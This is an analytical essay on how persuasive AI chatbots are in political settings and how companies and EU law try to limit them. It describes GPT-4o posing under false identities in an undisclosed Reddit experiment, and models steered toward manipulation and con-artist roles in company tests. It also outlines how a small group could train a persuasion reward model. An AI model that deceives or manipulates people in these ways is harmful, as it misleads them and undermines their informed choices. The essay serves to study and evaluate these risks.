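| Levers study, first set of conversations | One month | 36 |
| Levers study, second set of conversations | One month | 42 |
| US election experiment | One month | About 33 |
| Lower college fees for immigrants, chatbot, average of three questions | Five weeks | 57 |
| Lower college fees for immigrants, video of a teacher, average of three questions | Five weeks | 56 |

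The levers study's figures, 36 and 42 per cent, cover only people who had talked to GPT-4o and answered both surveys. Rand, who gave the American figure, also told AFP that "around half" of the effect remained in Britain, which is a little more than the study found.

The last two rows come from the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which participants either talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or watched a three-minute video of a teacher. The conversation's effect was about the same size as the video's at first and faded at about the same rate.

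How much of the effect seems to last also depends on the question. On the single question of whether immigrants living in the country illegally should pay the lower fees, support rose by about 13 percentage points in both groups, and about 5 points of that rise remained five weeks later. That is 38 per cent of the original effect, close to the figure in the levers study, but when the same people's answers to three questions were averaged, 57 per cent lasted. About a third of the participants didn't answer the follow-up, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

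With only one follow-up, we can't tell how the effect changes afterwards. If 40 per cent of it survives each month, 16 per cent is left after two months and 6 per cent after three. Or it may fade quickly at first and then level off, as the conspiracy experiment suggests, since belief was still lower after two months. The difference matters a lot to a campaign that starts talking to people in the summer before an autumn election.

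### People argue less with a machine

In the contest with professional persuaders, nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, whereas people who open a chatbot usually know they are talking to a machine. This difference could work in a chatbot's favour.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that isolate the effect of believing that one is talking to an AI. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI, and others believed they were talking to another participant. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue for the opposite of whatever the person had first said. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

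Tomaino thinks this is because people see little point in arguing with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many explained that it can't really hold an opinion or that its position is hard-coded. Someone who doesn't expect to win an argument may not bother to think of objections, so the other side's case goes unanswered.

But Chen and colleagues found no such advantage when their chatbot introduced itself as an AI to some people and as a human to others. The two versions' effects differed by 0.00 on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.065 either way, so any real difference was probably less than a fifth of the chatbot's total effect of 0.36.

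The findings may disagree because the topics differed. Few people have rehearsed arguments about when to exercise, so whether they bother to make one could matter more there. On immigration, people may already know the objections and think of them no matter who is talking. Some participants may also not have believed that the "human" in Chen and colleagues' experiment was human. Tomaino's account doesn't give the size of his effect, so it's hard to say how much it would add in practice.

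People may also trust a chatbot less outside an experiment. The website PsyPost points out that Chen and colleagues' participants knew they were in a scientific study, which may have made the AI seem neutral. A chatbot with a political party's logo on it would seem less neutral.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

A message has to reach people before it can persuade them. Chen and colleagues tried to include both steps by estimating what a campaign would pay for each extra person who supports its position a month later:

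cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / increase in the share of people who support the position

For the chatbot, they assumed an increase of 5 percentage points, which is what remained at the five-week follow-up. They then recruited people in three ways and calculated what each conversation cost, including about five cents for running the model.

| How people were recruited | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
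|---|---|---|
| Meta advert, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The advert that offered no payment cost $199.74 and produced only 55 conversations, counting everyone who sent at least one message. Offering people a dollar lowered the cost per conversation because more of them accepted.

Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of ordinary campaigning using YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip. A video had produced a lasting increase of 5 points in their experiment, but people watch an advert at home less attentively than in a study. They therefore asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would survive. The median answer was 14 per cent, with a range from 1 to 60 per cent. They used the lowest answer, which meant assuming that an advert persuades 0.05 per cent of viewers. At $50 per thousand views, that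 comes to $100 per persuaded voter.

Simon quotes the result as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for chatbots, against $100 for traditional methods. But the comparison assumes that adverts keep only 1 per cent of their measured effect outside the experiment, while chatbots keep all of theirs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate how well the chatbot would do. With their other numbers unchanged, adverts are cheaper than any of the three chatbot methods if they keep more than about 2 per cent of their effect. At the middle answer of 14 per cent, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

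Applying the same 14 per cent to the chatbot would raise its cost to between $340 and $530. That probably discounts the chatbot too heavily, since someone who types replies to it is at least paying attention. But even with no discount, $48 is far more than $7, so the estimate doesn't show that chatbots are the cheaper way to persuade people.

In later experiments by Chen and colleagues, which used newer models, chatbots raised support for the lower fees by about 20 percentage points instead of 13. If the same share of the effect lasted five weeks, the chatbot's cost would fall to between about $31 and $47. But the researchers measured opinions only straight after the conversation, so nobody knows whether that much of the effect would last.

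The same experiments also give reason for caution about claims that chatbots are several times as persuasive as political advertising. The estimate of roughly four times for the American election experiment compares the chatbot's effect with those of adverts in earlier studies, which used different participants and methods. When people in the same survey either watched a video or talked to a chatbot, the chatbot's effect was about one and a half times as large as the video's.

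In these calculations, a "persuaded voter" is someone who moved from opposing a policy, or having no view on it, to agreeing with it at least slightly, and who may not have changed their vote.

### Getting people to talk at all

Reach is limited by more than money. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, according to Chen and colleagues. If all of them talked to the chatbot, it would win over about 5,500 people. A Meta advert can reach far more people, but few respond. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering a dollar, 73 (less than 1 per cent) had a conversation in which they sent at least two messages.

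Multiplying that share by the 5-point lasting effect gives an average increase in support of 0.044 percentage points among everyone who saw the advert. Chen and colleagues assumed an effect of 0.05 points for a video advert, which was deliberately low. The chatbot has a much larger effect on each person who talks to it, but so few people do that its average effect is about the same as the one assumed for the video.

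Chen and colleagues estimate that if half of American adults saw the advert, 1.1 million would have a conversation and about 57,000 would come to support the policy. They call this a possible upper bound because people tend to respond better to a university's adverts than to those of other advertisers.

Simon's main argument, made in September 2026, is that AI persuasion is hard to carry over from experiments to ordinary life. He accepts the experimental results but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, he argues, and changing a view they have already formed is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit chatbots for the foreseeable future, whether they are used to win votes or to help people quit smoking.

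The levers study can't show whether its effects would carry over to ordinary life, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. They call voluntary attention a "critical bottleneck" because long conversations full of information persuade best, and few people may want to have them. Their participants talked for longer than they had to, so the hardest step may be getting people to start. But when Chen and colleagues recruited participants through Meta, more than a quarter of the people who sent the chatbot one message didn't send another, even though they were offered a dollar.

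### If AI is so persuasive, where are the effects?

Tadepalli went further in November 2026, after the American midterm elections. He argued that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a technology that persuades better than experts, we should be able to see it working, but that we can't.

His first piece of evidence is advertising. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that. If the adverts had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

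This is weak evidence about chatbots, because AI-generated adverts lack the back-and-forth that made conversations more persuasive in the levers study. An election result also can't show what would have happened without the adverts. Republicans might have lost by more, and polls can be wrong for many reasons unrelated to AI.

His evidence on text messages is more relevant. A few campaigns used chatbots to text with voters, and one reported that only 1.7 per cent of the people it contacted replied. Of those, 10 to 20 per cent stayed engaged for an hour or more, compared with nine minutes in the levers study, so the chatbot clearly held some people's attention. But if the campaign had contacted 100,000 people, only 1,700 would have replied and 170 to 340 would have stayed that long. Even if the chatbot won over a tenth of those who replied, the campaign would gain only 170 votes.

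The campaign's figures measure engagement rather than persuasion. To measure persuasion, the campaign would have had to choose at random which voters to contact, then compare everyone it contacted, including those who never replied, with everyone it didn't. Comparing those who replied with those who didn't would be misleading, because the people who replied were probably more sympathetic to begin with. Nobody seems to have published a randomised field trial of persuasive chatbots from the 2026 campaign.

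Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on groups in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT to produce propaganda. The first report covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads. Many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

These reports support the argument about attention, since the operations didn't gain an audience despite their fluent text. They are weaker evidence about persuasion, because the scale doesn't measure whether anyone who read the posts changed their mind. The first report also covers models much weaker than today's. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, which may be the clumsier ones.

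### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who hadn't signed up for a study, without telling them. According to Linch, the researchers ran anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit debate forum, and posted comments written by GPT-4o. The accounts reportedly persuaded people more successfully than 98 per cent of the forum's real users.

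The experiment was a serious ethical failure. The people who replied to these accounts had not agreed to take part and thought they were talking to another person. The model posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. An abuse survivor could have confided in a counsellor who didn't exist. The researchers dropped the study after a public backlash.

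Linch argues that the experiment's breach of ethical rules makes its result more informative in one respect, because people who use AI to manipulate others won't follow those rules either. OpenAI had earlier asked contractors to rate the quality of similar arguments by GPT-4o, which ranked at about the 78th percentile. The gap between that ranking and the experiment's result may mean that ordinary experiments underestimate what a model can do when nobody stops it from lying.

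The two rankings measure different things. One is based on ratings of arguments and the other on how often forum users said their view had changed, so the gap between them could have many causes. A rank also doesn't show how often the accounts succeeded. If most users hardly ever change anyone's mind, an account that succeeds one time in ten could rank near the top. Unlike the levers study, the forum study didn't measure opinions before and after, and its accounts used false identities, so it's impossible to tell how much of their success came from the arguments.

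People post on r/ChangeMyView because they want to read arguments against their own view, so the forum also removes the problem that Simon and Tadepalli consider most important, which is getting people to listen. A high success rate there suggests that AI can persuade people who are listening, but the experiments had already shown that.

### Could the effects be there but hard to see?

Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world influence than to the experiments, and places AI's overall persuasive ability between a typical person's and a typical professional's. His definition of persuasion includes getting people's attention and building relationships, so a chatbot can persuade better than canvassers in a ten-minute chat and still rank below them overall.

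But a lack of visible effects is good evidence only against large effects. Suppose a campaign had texted every voter, 1.7 per cent had replied, and the chatbot had persuaded a tenth of them to vote for its candidate. The candidate's share of the vote would have risen by 0.17 percentage points, far too little to notice in an election where the polls were wrong by four points. To measure that difference to within 0.1 points, even a well-designed trial would need about 1.9 million voters in each group, unless researchers had good information about how those people would otherwise have voted.

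Tadepalli's evidence therefore counts against the idea that chatbots are already swinging national elections. It doesn't rule out that they persuade some people, or that they have effects in a close race or among a small group of heavy users.

Another reply is that people now start these conversations themselves, so nobody has to buy adverts to get their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their comparison of AI with expert persuaders that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. They also cite research in which such conversations shifted political views. Some users also bring a chatbot into public arguments on social media.

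Some campaigns are trying to influence the information chatbots give about candidates. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for the board of a Denver transit authority who found that chatbots seemed to have no information about the election. He created profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information website, so that chatbots could draw on them. Consultants now advise candidates to appear on sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit for the same reason.

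This avoids the problem of getting people's attention, but it is a different kind of influence from that in the experiments. A voter who asks what a transit board does wants information, and nobody has instructed the chatbot to persuade her to take one side. The candidate can improve the material the chatbot finds, but he can't choose its arguments or answer her objections. Only someone who controlled the chatbot's prompt or training could combine the attention people already give it with the persuasive methods that worked in the levers study.

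## Who could train such a model, and what limits them?

The companies that run popular chatbots are in the best position to train and use a persuasive model, because they control the prompts and training and already have people's attention. Other groups also have some of what they would need.

| Who | What they have | What they lack most |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | The best models, computing power, users | Records of how users' opinions change |
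| Campaigns and advertisers | Money, contact lists, data on clicks and donations | Access to the best models' weights, willing listeners |
| States | Money, staff, sometimes AI companies at home | An audience abroad |
| Small groups | Open models | Labelled data, listeners |

### What each group would need

An AI company has many chat logs, but it would have to ask users for their opinions to turn them into labelled data. It would have little trouble finding people to talk to its model. *Artificial Influence* describes Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft created and that had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. Its designers optimised it for long conversations, and it averaged 23 turns per session, compared with nine for text conversations between people. The levers study got its results from conversations that averaged seven turns, though long conversations aren't necessarily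 persuasive.

Campaigns could afford the labeled conversations. The 56,283 conversations behind the levers study's reward model would cost about $135,000 at $2.39 each, the price Chen and colleagues paid for a conversation through Prolific. Political advertisers spent more than $14 billion before the 2020 US election, about 100,000 times that total. Campaigns also run experiments by sending different messages to different people and counting donations. But they can't retrain a commercial model without its owner's help, and most voters don't answer campaign texts.

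A state can pay for data and computing power, and it may be able to pressure AI companies at home. It has more trouble reaching people abroad, and some influence operations that tried ended up replying to their own posts. Its own citizens are easier to reach if it controls the media or can decide which chatbots they use.

A small group can download an open model, and it wouldn't need much computing power to copy the method that worked best. Suppose it trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 56,283 seven-turn conversations, each 3,000 tokens (fragments of text) long and split after every turn, as in the levers study. One pass through the data would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A single chip that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in about four days.

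The data would cost far more than the chip. The group could use free data instead, such as Anthropic's persuasion dataset or debates from r/ChangeMyView, but these contain written arguments and forum posts rather than chats with measured changes of opinion. It is also unclear whether a small reward model would work as well as the one in the levers study, which was a version of GPT-4o. Researchers could fine-tune GPT-4o only because OpenAI allowed it, and OpenAI could refuse others.

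### A few hands or many?

If persuasion depends on having the best AI models, influence could concentrate in the few companies that own them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests now decided by people's motivation, reasoning and skill could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI. A campaign with a stronger model might then win even if its opponent had better arguments.

If open models are good enough, the ability will spread instead. Scammers and propagandists have needed people to hold conversations with their targets, and a chatbot removes that limit. Nobody can recall an open model after release or see who is running it.

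The 8B model that matched one version of GPT-4o shows that a small open model can be fairly persuasive, but the best commercial models in the same study were much more persuasive with only a prompt. Small groups could therefore have a usefully persuasive model while companies keep a large lead.

The lead in reaching people is probably more important. A small group with an excellent model still has to find people who will talk to it, whereas a company could change the instructions of a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people already use. Many groups may become able to train persuasive models while a few companies still have most of the audience.

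Outsiders can check a company's chatbot by asking it the same political questions every week and seeing whether the answers change. That wouldn't help against thousands of small operators, but they would at least oppose one another, whereas a single company that favoured one side in every conversation would face no opposition on its own service.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion, and partly brought it back

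In December 2023, OpenAI made persuasion one of four risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. It graded each risk from low to critical, and for persuasion "critical" meant a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, which is far beyond anything in the experiments.

OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability closely only if it meets five criteria:

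- There is a plausible way for it to cause severe harm.
- Tests can measure it.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- People couldn't have done the same with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to put right.

OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit these criteria but didn't say which ones it failed. It may have failed on severity, because chatbots could swing an election without killing anyone or destroying any property. It is unlikely to have failed on measurement, since the levers study estimated some effects to within a fraction of a point.

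The company also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where online content came from. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). The framework still requires them if there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. But a large gain in persuasiveness wouldn't trigger those tests, because persuasion is no longer a tracked capability.

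OpenAI brought persuasion back into its policies in May 2026, but in a weaker form. Its second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), explains how it complies with new laws in California and the EU. The framework lists four risks, one of which is "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. It defines tiers of increasingly dangerous models for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI thinks monitoring how people use a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

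Monitoring makes sense for influence operations, which depend on how people use a model as well as on how persuasive it is. But OpenAI can monitor only its own systems, and monitoring wouldn't restrain OpenAI itself.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the main reasons were cybersecurity and models that got past their safeguards, so persuasion may not return to the framework.

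### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now defines the threshold as a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", where the change is likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

Google DeepMind's threshold does not include a number. A 15-point shift in support for a carbon target might count as substantial, but it is hard to say whether it would cause severe harm. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change a lot.

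If a model reached the threshold, Google DeepMind would have to judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it. The company would also aim to protect the weights against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals. It would not aim for its highest level of security, because it believes that manipulation does harm more slowly than some other threats and that society can defend itself.

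When Google DeepMind decides whether a risk is acceptable, its policy allows it to consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. If a persuasive open model were already available, the company could conclude that its own model added little risk. frontierrisk notes in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that these decisions rely on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

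Anthropic has been more hesitant. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but considered the subject too poorly understood for a formal commitment. It has relied instead on its usage policy, which it loosened in 2025 after finding that a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The policy's restrictions now focus on deception, election disruption and voter targeting.

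Usage policies depend on enforcement. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all argued for political positions when researchers told them to. A ban may let a company close a campaign's account, but the model may still do what the campaign asks.

### What EU law prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

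A chatbot that argued for a new railway with accurate figures would be legal under this article, however persuasive it was. If it made up the figures, it might count as deceptive, but the authorities would still have to show that it distorted people's decisions and was likely to do significant harm, and a change on an opinion scale wouldn't be enough to show this.

The Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. One way to comply is to follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), as its lead drafters explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Companies that follow it must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it and assess it again. The Code is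 probably why manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's policy a year after the company had dropped persuasion.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this most advanced group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training the largest Llama model in the levers study took about 3.6 × 10²⁵. If the 8B version was trained on the same amount of text, its training took about 7 × 10²³, or one-fourteenth of the threshold. Computing power is therefore a poor guide to which models could be made persuasive.

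### Do any of these rules reach a private user of an open model?

Someone who fine-tunes an open model at home is mostly outside these rules.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it stop private fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ban on campaigning | Users of OpenAI's products | No |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's risk policies | The companies themselves | No |
| EU code of practice | Providers of the most advanced models that choose to follow it | No |
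| AI Act's ban on manipulation | Those who sell, supply or use a manipulative system | No, but it may apply once the model is in use |

Only the AI Act's ban could apply to this person, and only after the training, because it covers putting a manipulative system on the market or using it. The Act largely exempts purely personal, non-professional use. A group that used a deceptive chatbot to influence voters in the EU could break the law, but the authorities would have to find the group to enforce it.

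A company's main chance to prevent this is before it releases the model's weights. Google DeepMind acknowledges that once weights are public, people may be able to remove any safeguards. Before release, a company should therefore test how persuasive others could make the model, as well as how persuasive it already is.

### How companies test for persuasion

Companies release models with system cards, which report on the models' abilities and risks. OpenAI's December 2024 card for o1 describes tests from when the company still tracked persuasion as a risk category. In one test, o1 played a con artist trying to get money out of another model. In another, it had to trick a model into saying a secret word. OpenAI also had people compare o1's arguments with human ones from r/ChangeMyView.

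The first two tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they use a model as the listener, so they have the same weakness as training on simulated audiences. The third used people's ratings of arguments instead of measured changes in their opinions.

Google DeepMind's tests are closer to the levers study. A representative told Axios for *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) that the company had developed new evaluations with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) describes how researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group gets a version without AI, another talks to a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, and the third talks to a model without that steering. Afterwards, the researchers measure attitudes again, give people a chance to act on them, and explain what the study was about.

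They measure how well manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily the model attempts it (propensity). These tests should also include the methods a determined developer would use. Google DeepMind says it tries to give models suitable tools and extra computing power during its evaluations. For persuasion, that could mean using a reward model to choose among candidate replies, which helped the Llama models in the levers study much more than the commercial ones. A company that tests only the ordinary version of an open model could therefore underestimate what others can do with it.

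### Would labels and warnings help?

The simplest defence is to tell people that they are talking to a machine. This would have prevented the Zurich researchers' chatbot from posing as a trauma counsellor, and protecting people from false identities is a good enough reason to require it. But there is no sign in the experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Tomaino that disclosure makes AI less persuasive.

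A general warning that the chatbot would try to persuade people didn't prevent the effect in the election experiments either. But every group received the warning, so the experiments can't rule out that it reduced the effect.

More specific warnings look more promising. In the paid quiz, people who had recognized that one of Claude's arguments was false followed its later advice less often. A warning that a particular claim is wrong might have a similar effect, but this is a guess based on an exploratory result. Someone would also have to check the claims fast enough for the warning to be useful.

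### Would chatbots persuade less if they had to be truthful?

A truthfulness rule would address the clearest harm in the levers study, where some of the most persuasive models got many facts wrong. Developers can make models more truthful. *Artificial Influence* reports that GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, rose from about 29 to 59 per cent after training with human feedback. But that test doesn't involve persuasion, and Wen and colleagues found that the same kind of training can teach a model to make wrong answers more convincing.

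An accurate chatbot might be just as persuasive as an inaccurate one, because false claims didn't seem to work better than true ones. A model can also mislead people by choosing only the facts that suit its side. Requiring chatbots to be truthful would leave people better informed, but it might not make them harder to persuade.

Slowing the chatbot down has stronger experimental support, because it removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters. A rule requiring all chatbots to slow down would inconvenience people who use them to write code or summarise reports, but it might be reasonable for chatbots that contact voters for a campaign.

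### Should companies be allowed to train on conversations?

Another option is to restrict training on users' conversations. An update to GPT-4o showed that training on users' feedback can make a model sycophantic, but nobody has tested whether this restriction would make models less persuasive.

A ban on training on users' conversations would do little to stop deliberate persuasion training, because a developer could pay volunteers instead. It would also hinder developers from fixing ordinary faults that users report. A narrower rule could forbid companies from experimenting on users' political opinions without their consent. This would block the most valuable source of data, randomised conversations with opinion ratings before and after, without affecting most other training.

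Such a rule would need an exception for safety research. Google DeepMind's tests and the levers study both collect this kind of data, and researchers need it to measure how persuasive the models are.

A ban on all persuasive AI would block much more. Save the Children could not use a chatbot to raise money, a doctor could not offer one to help patients stop smoking, and the chatbots that talked people out of conspiracy theories would be illegal. Burtell and Woodside also point out that if only commercial companies have to obey a ban, persuasive power may shift to states and criminals. They considered prohibition, labels, truthful AI and legal remedies, and concluded that none would be completely effective.
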